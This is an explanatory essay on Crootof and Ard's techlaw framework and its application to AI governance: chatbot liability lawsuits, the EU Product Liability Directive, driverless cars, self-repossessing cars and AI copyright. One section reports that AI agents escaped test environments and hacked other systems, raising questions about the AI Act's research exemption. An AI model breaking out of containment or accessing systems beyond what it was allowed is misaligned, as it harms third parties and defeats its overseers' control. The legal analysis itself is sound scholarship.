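# BJ Ard and Rebecca Crootof's Techlaw Framework Applied to AI Governance

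## What the framework is and how it works

Techlaw, short for "technology law", is the study of how law and technology encourage, hold back or redirect each other's development. Rebecca Crootof, of the University of Richmond, and BJ Ard, of the University of Wisconsin, are law professors who have tried to give the subject a method. Their paper *Structuring Techlaw* (2021) proposes three steps for deciding how law should respond to any technology, old or new.

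Ard and Crootof define "technology" broadly, as any combination of tools, machines, products, processes and techniques that extends what people can do. Their method is for "legal actors", meaning anyone who makes, interprets or enforces rules, or who influences how they develop. This includes not only judges and legislators but also agency officials, practising lawyers, treaty negotiators, policy advocates and academics.

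The article responds to legal scholars' tendency to take one technology at a time and ask whether it is "exceptional". If they decide it is, they call for new law or a new regulator; if not, they conclude that existing rules will do. As an example of the second conclusion, Crootof and Ard cite *Maryland v. King* (2013), in which the US Supreme Court dismissed concerns about taking DNA with a mouth swab because it considered the swab the modern equivalent of fingerprinting. They grant that individual studies of this kind can be useful, but people who work on different technologies keep meeting the same questions and answering them from scratch. For instance, people in content moderation, medicine and warfare are all debating whether a human should stay in the decision process.

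People also talk past each other within a single debate when they ask different questions. One person may ask whether Uber drivers are "employees" under the law as written, while another asks whether treating them as employees leads to fair and efficient outcomes. A good answer to one question may not answer the other.

### The three steps

The first step is to identify the kind of legal uncertainty at issue. Crootof and Ard distinguish three kinds, which they introduce with the example of a self-driving car on a highway.

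An *application uncertainty* is doubt about whether and how existing law applies to a thing, a person or organisation, or an activity. For example, it may be unclear whether a highway speed limit written with human drivers in mind applies to a self-driving car. Some application uncertainties are *gaps*, where it is unclear whether any existing law applies. Others are *overlaps*, where several laws apply and it is unclear how they fit together. The same facts can often be described as either. Crootof and Ard borrow a classroom example from the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who asks students to imagine a world with one set of laws for houses and another for boats, in which somebody then invents the houseboat. A lawyer who wants to keep the old rules will describe an overlap and argue about which set fits better, while a lawyer who wants new rules will describe a gap.

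Now suppose that the speed limit does apply. Should it? If its purpose is to protect people from drivers who cannot react quickly enough at high speed, it may make little sense for a car with much faster reactions. If its purpose is to cut pollution or save fuel, it makes as much sense as ever. This is a *normative uncertainty*: doubt about whether the law, as it applies, achieves its aims, or what those aims should be. A rule is *underinclusive* if it misses conduct that it must reach to serve its purpose, and *overinclusive* if it restricts valuable conduct needlessly. On the reaction-time view, the speed limit is a candidate for overinclusion. (Moral philosophers use "normative uncertainty" for something else, namely doubt about which moral principles are correct.)

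Crootof and Ard also describe *institutional uncertainties*, which are doubts about which body has the authority, competence and legitimacy to decide. A court can extend the speed limit to self-driving cars, but it lacks a legislature's general power to make law. A legislature has that power but lacks an agency's specialist knowledge. Even the federal highway safety agency's extensive knowledge of roads doesn't make it expert in robotics.

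Crootof and Ard treat the three kinds of legal uncertainty as rough groupings, and resolving one kind can create problems of another. Closing every gap in a rule may leave it overinclusive. A court may read a statute broadly to keep it working, and an agency may leave a gap alone because it thinks it is the wrong body to fill it. Using the classification requires people to say which of these things they are doing. A judge who rules that the speed limit "simply applies" may be relying on an unstated view of its purpose, and the method makes that view explicit so that others can dispute it.

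The second step is to choose an approach. A *permissive approach* is a presumption against new regulation until someone shows that harms are likely and serious enough to justify it. A *precautionary approach* is a presumption for regulating in advance, through a ban, a moratorium or a duty to show safety first. American drug law is precautionary, since a company must produce evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it. The two approaches are ends of a range. Crootof and Ard think that most people choose an approach without noticing, although the choice has lasting effects, including on who must seek any change in the law.

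Legal actors choose a legal response only after that. They can extend existing law, usually by analogy with something it already covers, or create new law. In rare cases, they can reassess the whole regime, including its aims and the institutions that run it. Extending existing law is by far the most common response. One example of reassessment is the right to privacy, which no American court had acknowledged until Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for it after the portable camera arrived.

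Both permissive and precautionary approaches can use either existing law or new law. In one of Crootof and Ard's examples, the US Congress took a permissive approach by creating law that limited the liability of online services for what their users post. In another, a military legal adviser could take a precautionary approach by reading the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons to bar any autonomous weapon that cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Crootof and Ard also concede that their sequence is idealised. A court cannot pass a statute even if the analysis favours one, and will usually respond in the way its role allows.

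### Why the method starts from uncertainty

Crootof and Ard's draft coursebook, *Technology Law* (2025), gives the example of whether the newest Honda Civic should obey the same speed limits as last year's model. The answer is obviously yes, but only because many laws already apply to cars (safety standards, tort law, product liability, traffic enforcement) and the two models are so similar that nobody notices drawing the analogy. Crootof and Ard draw attention to such easy cases because they show what a legal system does when it handles change well. Most existing law works for most new technologies. For example, the inventor of a wholly new gadget must still follow commercial law when selling it, and is liable in tort for hitting someone with it.

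Ard and Crootof leave the question "What is new?" out of their method because someone who studies only startling inventions sees only the cases where the law falls short, and will naturally conclude that law cannot keep up with technology. Focusing on novelty can also hide useful precedents. They suggest that if somebody invented a teleporter, regulators might learn from sixteenth-century shipping about controlling the spread of disease, and from 3D printers about what happens to rules that depend on inspecting things at the point of sale.

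Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gives novelty a much larger role. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), he argued that robotics has "essential qualities" different from those of the internet, and that these would prompt a distinct conversation about law. This is a form of *technological exceptionalism*, the view that some technologies have special features that call for new law or institutions. The article inspired Crootof and Ard because it applied lessons from internet law to robots, but they reject Calo's condition that a technology must be exceptional to deserve such treatment.

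Calo looked for a technology's essential qualities, whereas Crootof and Ard look for *legally salient characteristics*, the features of a technology or its use that matter for a particular legal question. For example, the fact that a wagon and a car both have four wheels may be relevant to a rule about axles but irrelevant to a speed limit. Crootof and Ard draw on the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin, who replied to Calo in 2015 that it may be unhelpful to treat some of a technology's features as fixed and essential, because people keep finding new uses for it.

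Calo has since published a general method in the book *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach* (2025). Wu (2026), in *Book review*, describes its four steps: define the technology, envision how it affects people's lives, analyse it against a stated normative baseline, and justify a legal intervention. Gervais (2026), in *A Method for the Madness of Tech Law*, particularly praises the careful definition. The two camps look closer than they did in 2015, since Calo also holds that a technology's power to shape behaviour depends on social circumstances. But his method still begins by identifying the technology's essential attributes, while Crootof and Ard's begins with a doubt about the law. This difference has practical consequences for AI, because a judge can decide whether a speed limit binds a driverless car without first settling what counts as artificial intelligence.

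Liu, Maas, Danaher and colleagues (2020), who also object to piecemeal work, offer a second rival approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*. They describe lawmakers playing "whack-a-mole" with AI. Early bans on deepfakes in Virginia, California and China targeted specific harms such as forged pornography, while the emphasis on fake video drew attention away from fake text, which may be more useful for political propaganda. They propose a general model of "legal disruption", built for AI and, they think, adaptable to later technologies. Under this model, a development is disruptive only if it can fundamentally displace core legal presumptions, subvert legal principles or systematically distort the working of a legal system. Crootof and Ard see no need for such a high threshold, because any technology can raise all three kinds of uncertainty as its uses and surroundings change.

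They are right that a threshold would screen out ordinary cases that would be instructive. But a severity test gives a legislature with limited time some way to set priorities, which is useful if regulators' attention follows hype, as Liu and colleagues worry it does. Crootof and Ard do not begin with such a test. In the coursebook, they simply invite readers to consider which uncertainties are worth exploring. Severity comes in at the second step, where choosing between a permissive and a precautionary approach requires weighing the risks. Maas has moved towards a still broader model. In *The technology triad*, Hopster and Maas (2023) add changes in ethical values to those in technology and law.

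### The law of the horse

An older objection is that there is no distinct field to study. In 1996 Judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on the law of cyberspace that its subject was no more coherent than "the law of the horse". He took the phrase from Gerhard Casper, a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school, who was proud that the school offered no such course. Many cases concern horse sales, horse kicks, veterinary care or prizes at horse shows, but Easterbrook argued that a course collecting them would be shallow and would miss the principles that unify each area of law. Students would do better to learn torts, property and commercial law, even if they planned to work in the horse trade. He also argued that lawyers should hesitate before prescribing special rules for new technology, because they know little about computers and their predictions are very likely to be false.

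Lawrence Lessig gave the best-known reply in 1999. He argued that studying cyberspace was worthwhile because it showed something true of regulation in general, that the design of a space constrains people as surely as law does. For example, no statute forbids stealing skyscrapers, because the architecture of the physical world already protects them.

In *Technology Law*, Crootof and Ard agree with Easterbrook that nobody needs a new "Law of [X]" whenever a device causes a furor, and with Lessig that studying a single technology can improve our understanding of law as a whole. They say both men overlooked the middle ground of studying the relationship between law and technologies in general. Easterbrook's remedy also creates silos, with criminal lawyers dealing with sentencing algorithms, patent lawyers with AI inventions, and experts on armed conflict with autonomous weapons, each group starting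 from the beginning. Specialists are still necessary, since it takes a tax lawyer to ask what happens to a system that relies on payroll tax when firms replace workers with AI. But the questions of when to regulate, whom to regulate and whether to ban recur in all of these subjects.

This answers the charge of incoherence well, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of dilettantism. Someone who studies drones, chatbots and gene editing will probably know less about each than a specialist, and the method's second step requires the kind of forecast that Easterbrook distrusted. Crootof and Ard accept that nobody can predict all of a technology's social effects, so they aim only to "re-solve" a legal question, by which they mean finding an answer that is workable for now and returning to it later.

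Kaminski (2021), in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene*, says more bluntly that Easterbrook "was wrong." She credits Joel Reidenberg's work from the late 1990s with the unifying principles that Easterbrook thought the field lacked, chiefly that the design of technology is itself a source of rules. She cites Crootof and Ard's article when discussing the debate over exceptionalism, then makes a narrower argument. She argues that every legal principle presupposes an "imagined regulatory scene", a typical situation that lawmakers and judges have in mind. American free-speech doctrine, for example, developed around broadcasting, with one speaker and many passive listeners, and online platforms changed that situation. Crootof and Ard would call such a change a source of normative uncertainty. Kaminski adds an explanation of how a rule can stop serving its purpose while its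 wording stays the same.

### From article to coursebook

In a favorable review for Jotwell, *No Machines in the Garden* (2021), Michael Madison called the article a field guide to problems in law and technology, more a tool for understanding than a method for deciding particular cases. He noted that Crootof and Ard gave many illustrations but never took one problem through the whole framework, and that they left the comparison of institutions to a later paper. He also wondered about the emphasis on uncertainty. Some scholars hold that people's ability to contest what a law means is essential to the rule of law, in which case uncertainty is partly something to protect. The published article addresses this a little by acknowledging that a gap can leave room for innovation or prompt more careful thought.

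Crootof later applied the framework in *Remote Repossession* (2024), which considers a lender that uses a car's autonomous features to make it drive itself away after a missed payment. In a conventional analysis, she would have identified public safety as the purpose of repossession law and advised judges accordingly. By listing the uncertainties more widely, she found other threatened interests, including an interest in some due process and human contact. Choosing between approaches then led her to recommend that lawmakers codify those rights in advance, because judges who decide one dispute at a time are badly placed to consider them all. She fairly concedes in the coursebook that someone who had never heard of the method could have reached the same conclusions, so its value, like a checklist's, lies in thoroughness and saved effort.

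The finished coursebook appeared in 2026. University of Richmond's *A new framework for understanding technology law* (2026) describes it as the first open-access coursebook on technology law, free for anyone to read and adapt. The coursebook applies the method to railways, smartphones and imaginary teleporters. Crootof's examples in the announcement include a chatbot that gives faulty medical advice.

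The definition of normative uncertainty changed between the 2021 article and the October 2025 draft. In the article, a normative uncertainty arose when the law was arguably unable to accomplish its aims, so the analysis began from an existing rule with a purpose, such as the speed limit. In the draft, it arises whenever values or policy leave open what the law ought to do, so a legislature with no AI statute can face one too. The change is partly one of emphasis, because the article had already noted that doubts about a rule can turn into doubts about its purpose. Its example was facial recognition, where some critics want the systems to be equally accurate for every demographic group and others ask whether anyone should use them at all.

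## Whether existing law covers AI systems and serves its purpose

Crootof and Ard claim that most existing law works for most new technologies, adapting a remark by the international-law scholar Louis Henkin about how reliably nations keep their obligations. Their claim holds for AI too. It is uncontroversial that a company selling an AI system has to keep its contracts, pay its taxes and avoid fraud.

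In doubtful cases, such as the houseboat, the choice between "gap" and "overlap" is partly tactical. Both people who want new law and companies that want no regulation can argue that there is a gap, as Airbnb did when it argued that hotel laws should not apply to it. Talk of overlaps can also mislead. For example, asking whether Uber is a data company or a taxi service implies that it must be one or the other, though both sets of rules could apply.

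### A chatbot that gives harmful advice

In the University of Richmond's announcement of the coursebook, Crootof asked whether a company is liable when its chatbot gives faulty medical advice, and whether it is an accessory to a crime when the chatbot's advice helps someone commit a mass shooting. Courts already have lawsuits about both situations. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication and in effect practised medicine without a licence.

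In the medical cases, a lawyer using Crootof and Ard's method would first ask which body of law applies. American law generally makes the seller of a defective product strictly liable for injuries, so the injured person need not prove negligence, but someone hurt by a service usually must. If the chatbot's reply is speech, the First Amendment may limit both kinds of claim.

Crootof and Ard discuss a similar doubt about smart speakers. If an ordinary speaker stops working, the buyer can rely on a warranty that the law implies in every sale of goods by a merchant. A smart speaker combines a device with an online voice service, so it is unclear whether the warranty applies if the company remotely switches off the smart features. A chatbot is even less like ordinary goods, since many users never buy a device for it. In its own court filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". National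 Law Review expects this description to be decisive if a court accepts it.

Ard and Crootof's example about speech concerns software code. In 1998 the US Congress banned trafficking in tools that break the copy protection on films and music. It expected pirates to sell physical "black boxes", but hackers posted decryption code online, and one of them argued in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that distributing the code was protected speech. The court agreed that code has expressive content but upheld the ban because code is also a working tool. By the same reasoning, a judge could accept that a chatbot's reply is speech and still let an injured user sue.

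*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an older case that Crootof and Ard do not discuss, is closer to the pastor's. Two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass.

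A chatbot offers general information, like the encyclopedia, but people also use it to make immediate decisions, like the chart. Unlike either, it answers one person who has just described their symptoms, as a doctor would. Under Crootof and Ard's method, which of these characteristics are legally salient depends on the rule's purpose. If product liability is meant to encourage testing by whoever is best able to do it, it matters that OpenAI can test and change ChatGPT's behaviour while the user can't. If the main concern is that liability would make publishers afraid to publish, the encyclopedia is the better comparison.

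Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* proposes a simpler test. A company would be liable for a chatbot's advice whenever a human would be liable for giving it, and would have the same free-speech defences. This avoids having to decide whether a chatbot is a product, but it doesn't settle which human to compare the chatbot to. A doctor who recommends a dangerous dose may well be liable, while a friend who casually does so probably isn't.

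### What the courts have decided

The best-known American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a federal trial court in Florida issued in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had used Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, and had allegedly fallen in love with one from *Game of Thrones*. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway made no finding about what caused the death.

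Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from its defects, such as the lack of age checks, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold, "at this stage", that the chatbot's output was speech.

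In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman calls this distinction between an app and its content "completely nonsensical". He argues that designing an app is expression, and that nobody can discuss its defects without discussing what it does. He also thinks it obvious that words strung together are speech, whoever the speaker is. He is probably right about that, but *Corley* suggests that it would not settle the case. He also argued that the First Amendment bars governments from requiring age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking them. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month later in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, when it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on sexually explicit websites.

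Goldman's objection is stronger when applied to bad medical advice. An engineer can identify a missing age check without reading any conversation, whereas the pastor is complaining about what ChatGPT told him. He could argue that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to send people with his symptoms to a doctor. But he would have to prove this from the replies themselves, and OpenAI could cite the mushroom case in response.

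*Garcia* will not resolve the question, because Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with other suits, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Later rulings have added little. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit proceed over a man who killed his mother and then himself, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the judge was deciding whether to wait for related cases in state court. Courts must also decide whether AI companies can rely on Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from liability for other people's posts. National Law Review lists Section 230 among the defences AI companies may raise, but it is doubtful that text from a company's own model counts as someone else's.

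Plaintiffs suing AI companies mostly try to extend existing law. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) finds that they rely on familiar doctrines such as negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. The plaintiffs in *Raine*, for example, argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. State attorneys general have also sued. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe eight of these suits, which were announced on the same day in October, used the same counsel and shared long identical passages.

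One pending case raises an issue similar to Crootof's second question. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has also told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). This is a civil suit, so it won't establish whether a company can be an accessory. Prosecutors generally have to prove that an accessory meant to help with the crime, which is difficult if nobody at the company knew about it.

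Even if courts apply strict product liability to chatbots, whether they should is a normative question. Goldman worries that Conway's treatment of Google, which allegedly helped to build the underlying model, could make any supplier of a model liable for whatever other firms build with it. Suppliers might then stop offering their models to outside developers, in which case the rule would be overinclusive. But if a company could escape the rule just by calling its software a service, the rule would be underinclusive, since the same fault can cause the same injury whether people download the software or use it online.

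### Software under the EU's new liability rules

The European Union adopted a new law in 2024, the revised Product Liability Directive, that defines software as a product. The preamble specifically mentions AI systems and applies the definition whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

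The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers digital services that a product needs to perform its functions, so a smart speaker's voice service counts as part of the speaker. It compensates people only for injury, property damage and lost data, so someone whose speaker has merely stopped working must turn to sales law. Claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

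The directive is less clear about bad advice, because its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that its chatbot's advice is the same kind of information. An injured user could reply that software that generates dangerous answers is failing at its main function, whereas a newspaper with a bad column has no physical defect. The user's argument seems better, but the directive's text does not settle the question.

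### Comparisons that fail

Crootof and Ard use autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets independently, to show that an analogy may work for one legal question and fail for another. When an army asks how it may lawfully use such a weapon, comparing it with conventional weapons is fairly helpful. (Even here there is a difficulty, since every new weapon must undergo a legal review and there is no precedent for reviewing one with emergent capabilities.)

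Comparing an autonomous weapon to a rifle doesn't help determine who is accountable for an unlawful killing, because a rifle does not choose its target. Comparing it to a human soldier also fails, because the threat of punishment cannot deter a machine. Crootof and Ard think child soldiers and combat animals are closer comparisons, since both can act independently and neither responds to that threat as an adult soldier would. But international criminal law does not hold children or animals liable, so under these comparisons there is still nobody to punish.

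War crimes usually require intent or recklessness, so prosecutors may have no case against a commander who used an autonomous weapon carefully and in good faith. Crootof concluded that this gap needs new law. In *War Torts* (2016) she proposed that states pay for serious violations by their autonomous weapons, much as companies pay for accidents. The law on child soldiers, which punishes the adults who recruit them, does not fill the gap. Recruiting young children is a crime whatever the children go on to do, so the same rule applied to autonomous weapons would amount to a ban. It would not establish how to deal with accidents involving lawful ones.

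Poor analogies can also produce bad rules. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 required submarines, like surface warships, to bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. Submarines had no room for these people, and navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War.

Crootof and Ard see a similar danger in the debate over how openly scientists should publish AI research. Many participants borrow assumptions from computer security, where researchers commonly disclose software flaws so that developers can fix them. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe questioned this comparison in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Disclosure tends to help defenders when they can quickly write and distribute a patch, but AI research may reveal dangers that have no such remedy. For example, if a paper shows how to generate convincing fake text, a software patch can't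 make readers less susceptible to it. The legally salient characteristic is how easily defenders can respond, and in this respect some AI research may have more in common with biology than with software. Shevlane and Dafoe recommended considering a wider range of comparisons, but they did not recommend secrecy as a general rule.

### Rules that assume a human driver

Sometimes a law clearly applies but serves its purpose badly. Crootof and Ard's examples include American rules that require a vehicle's brakes to be within the driver's reach and truck drivers to rest for ten hours a day. These rules make sense for human drivers, who have to work the brakes and who get tired. The rest rule may cause less trouble than Crootof and Ard suggest, because it limits the hours of human drivers and, read literally, doesn't require a driverless truck to stop for rest.

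In 2016 the federal highway safety agency told Google that it would treat the self-driving system as the "driver" of Google's cars. This resolved one application uncertainty, but another standard required a brake that the driver operates by foot. Treating software as the driver couldn't satisfy that requirement, so Google would need an exemption or a change in the rule.

The agency has been revising these standards piecemeal. In 2022 it adapted its crash-protection rules to vehicles built without steering wheels or other manual controls. In September 2025 it announced plans to revise rules on gear selectors, windscreen wipers and lights.

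The same assumption can make a law underinclusive. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead. Crootof and Ard add that vehicle law may require too little, for instance in the design of the controls through which people and automated systems interact.

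### Cars that repossess themselves

Crootof's *Remote Repossession* concerns another rule written with people in mind. American commercial law lets a lender take back a car without going to court, as long as this causes no "breach of the peace". In many states, a repossession agent must leave if the borrower is there and objects. If the car drives itself away at night, the borrower has no chance to object. A Ford patent application published in 2023 described a car that could move itself to a place where an agent could collect it more easily.

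If the car hits someone on the way, the ordinary tort question is who should pay. In *Technology Law*, Crootof explains that knowing about other technologies helped her even with this question. Technology tends to shift blame from those best able to prevent an accident to those closest to it. A court might therefore blame a pedestrian who stepped in front of the car and give too little attention to the company that sent it out.

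Using the method, Crootof noticed the loss of human contact, which matters even without an accident. A borrower who can talk to an agent can explain that the payment went through, or that a child is asleep in the back seat. There was little need for an explicit legal right to that conversation while every repossession involved a person.

In earlier work on household devices that companies can disable remotely, Crootof compared the company to a repossession agent, a public utility and a landlord. Each comparison gives the company a different duty to its customers. Crootof and Ard warn that the first court to choose one may influence both later law and the design of the devices, even if the comparison proves poor.

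### AI agents that left their test environments

An exemption can raise the same questions as a rule, as a current European dispute shows. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such testing because of its research exemption, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

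The exemption covers research, testing and development before a company puts a system or model on the market. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The companies could argue that they planned a test inside a closed environment and that escaping was not the system's intended purpose. This is a reasonable argument based on the Act's wording, but it would be much weaker for any model that was already on the market.

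In Crootof and Ard's terms, whether the exemption applies is an application uncertainty, and whether it should apply is a normative one. Legislators presumably exempted research because they expected its risks to stay in the laboratory. If so, an exemption that also covers attacks on other people's computers is too broad for its purpose. But a regulator who agrees may still have to ask legislators to change the text. The exemption removes only the AI Act's duties, so the companies remain subject to ordinary law on hacking and compensation.

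### Other work on liability, rights and copyright

Few scholars besides Crootof and Ard have applied all three steps of the framework to AI liability, AI rights or copyright. The two have continued this work, including in a handbook chapter, *Legal responses to techlaw uncertainties* (2024). Writers on chatbot liability address many of the same questions but usually start from a particular doctrine, such as product liability or free speech.

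A footnote in *Garcia* states that a chatbot is not a "person" and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights. Goldman calls this a strawman because nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot. The dispute was about the rights of the companies and their users. Separating these claims is useful because a court can protect people's access to a chatbot's output without ruling on the chatbot's own status.

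For copyright, the best starting point in Crootof and Ard's article is *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo rented small antennas to subscribers so that they could record broadcast television and watch it online. The company and the justices compared this service to three older ones, each comparison partly accurate. Aereo compared it to a home antenna and video recorder, which were lawful. The Supreme Court's majority compared it to cable television and held that Aereo infringed copyright. The dissenting justices compared it to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card, which would make the customers responsible for any illegal copying.

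AI developers compare training to a person reading, while copyright owners compare it to mass copying. The reading comparison gives developers limited help because, as Crootof and Ard point out, even reading an e-book can count as copying in American law. They present this as a possible case of overinclusion, in which rules written for publishers and pirates came to cover ordinary readers. To argue that the rules are overinclusive for training too, a developer would have to show that a company training a model on millions of books is more like the reader than the publisher.

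## When to regulate AI: the permissive and precautionary approaches

AI companies keep training models on other people's books while courts decide whether copyright law allows it, so waiting has consequences even if no one chose to wait. Crootof and Ard link the choice between waiting and acting early to temperament. Optimists about a technology assume that someone can fix any harm later, while pessimists prefer to prevent harm before it happens. The same person may be optimistic about self-driving cars and pessimistic about autonomous weapons.

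Habits within an industry also affect the choice between these approaches. Larouche and Yu (2025), in *Between Permission and Protection*, describe how a "protective" approach took hold in some innovative sectors, such as medicines, and a permissive one in others. AI is hard to place in either group because people can use the same model to look for new drugs and to write advertisements.

### The case for waiting

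Crootof and Ard accept that the permissive approach has to be the usual starting point, because lawmakers could not examine every small innovation without halting development. Early rules can also be wasted effort. In the late 1960s and 1970s, some international lawyers proposed entirely new legal regimes for weather-control technologies that never materialised.

Waiting also lets regulators see how people use a technology. In Mercatus Center's *Soft Law*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer makes a stronger version of this argument. Because design is a process of trial and error, he argues, nobody can know most of the ethical problems until consumers, businesses and governments start using the product. In his view, rules written for hypothetical worst cases then prevent useful inventions. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly argues that the urge to legislate is usually stronger than the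 case for it.

But some harms take decades to appear or are irreversible, as with asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A late rule may also work less well, even if it is better informed, because by the time regulators understand a technology, its design may have settled and its users may have spent too much on it to change. The social theorist David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. Crootof and Ard cite internet-connected appliances, voting machines and satellites, many of which are easy to hack because nobody imposed security rules early on. Their owners know about the weaknesses but don't want to pay for replacements.

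Facial recognition is their example of a technology that may be going the same way. Evan Selinger and Woodrow Hartzog, who want an immediate ban, fear that people will come to depend on it so heavily that they accept its harms as necessary for progress. The European Union has since restricted it. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act prohibits AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. It also bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. By the time these prohibitions took effect in 2025, the American company Clearview AI had already collected billions of pictures. The first prohibition covers creating or expanding a database, so it does not clearly cover someone who only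 searches an existing one.

### The case for restricting early

People who favour early restriction often appeal to the "precautionary principle", but they disagree about what it requires. Under a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strongest version would ban a technology until its safety is firmly established. Crootof and Ard avoid this dispute by describing precaution as an attitude that a legal actor can adopt to varying degrees.

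Ard and Crootof also argue that regulators can learn about a technology while restricting it, contrary to the common assumption that they can learn only by waiting. A moratorium can allow time for controlled study, and a milder restriction can require developers to share information. Either way, regulators learn before the design has settled, when rules can still influence it. This argument is good for drugs, which researchers can test on a sample of patients, but weaker for chatbots, because a controlled study would probably miss many of the ways millions of people end up using them.

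The main drawback of precaution is that people go without a technology's benefits. More testing of a cancer treatment may reveal a lethal side effect, but patients who needed the treatment may die in the meantime. Crootof and Ard also mention food irradiation, which kills bacteria. The US Food and Drug Administration's caution about it may have prevented a large reduction in deaths from infection. But precaution can sacrifice much less. For instance, Crootof's proposal in *Remote Repossession* to codify borrowers' rights in advance would delay little of value.

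### Whether cost-benefit analysis avoids the choice

Some scholars would rather not start with a presumption. Robert Hahn and Cass Sunstein, for example, argued in 2005 that regulators should weigh costs and benefits instead. Crootof and Ard reply that this analysis takes time, and regulators have to treat the technology in some way in the meantime. If they leave it unregulated while they wait, they are taking the permissive approach.

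Ard and Crootof are right that an interim rule is unavoidable, but cost-benefit analysis can still help to choose one. A regulator could roughly estimate the harm from a year of unregulated use and compare it with the benefits lost in a year's moratorium. The interim rule matters especially for AI because developers often replace a model within months, so a slow analysis may end after the model has left the market.

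Crootof and Ard's own test has two parts. The first is how serious and reversible the harm would be. Significant or irreversible threats justify precaution, while a permissive approach may suit technologies that seem harmless or are likely to lead to further inventions. The second is who would suffer if the decision proved wrong, and whether they could organise to get it changed.

### Which mistakes last

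The second part of the test relies on public-choice theory, which uses economic reasoning to explain political behaviour. The argument begins with who has to persuade lawmakers to change the rules. Under a permissive approach, people harmed by a technology have to seek restrictions, while under a precautionary approach, people who would benefit from it have to seek permission.

These groups are rarely equally able to do so. If a technology does a little harm to each of several million people, few of them have enough at stake to spend time and money on a campaign, and each can hope that somebody else will. A handful of companies that each earn a great deal from it have every reason to hire lobbyists. It follows that the two possible errors are not equally easy to correct:

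| Error | Who bears the cost | Who can organise | How likely is correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting a safe technology | Its makers, and people who go without it | The makers, who gain by proving it safe | Fairly likely, but perhaps too late for some people |
| Allowing a dangerous technology | The people it harms, who are often numerous and scattered | The victims, with difficulty, against organised makers | Less likely, and often slow |

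Leaded petrol illustrates the second error. Doctors and officials recognised the health risks in the 1920s. The American producer suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated, but the committee found no grounds for a ban after only about seven months, which was too short a time to detect slow poisoning. Industry lobbyists then fended off regulation for over 50 years, partly by obscuring the evidence of harm. This case suits the theory unusually well because the harm to any one person was hard to trace and the profits went to a few firms.

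Crootof and Ard add that a group's power matters as well as its size. In their example, people awaiting trial who must wear GPS ankle monitors lose a great deal of privacy but have little influence over legislators. *Technology Law* adds that access to information also helps a group win legal change. This is important for AI because companies usually know far more than the public about how their models fail.

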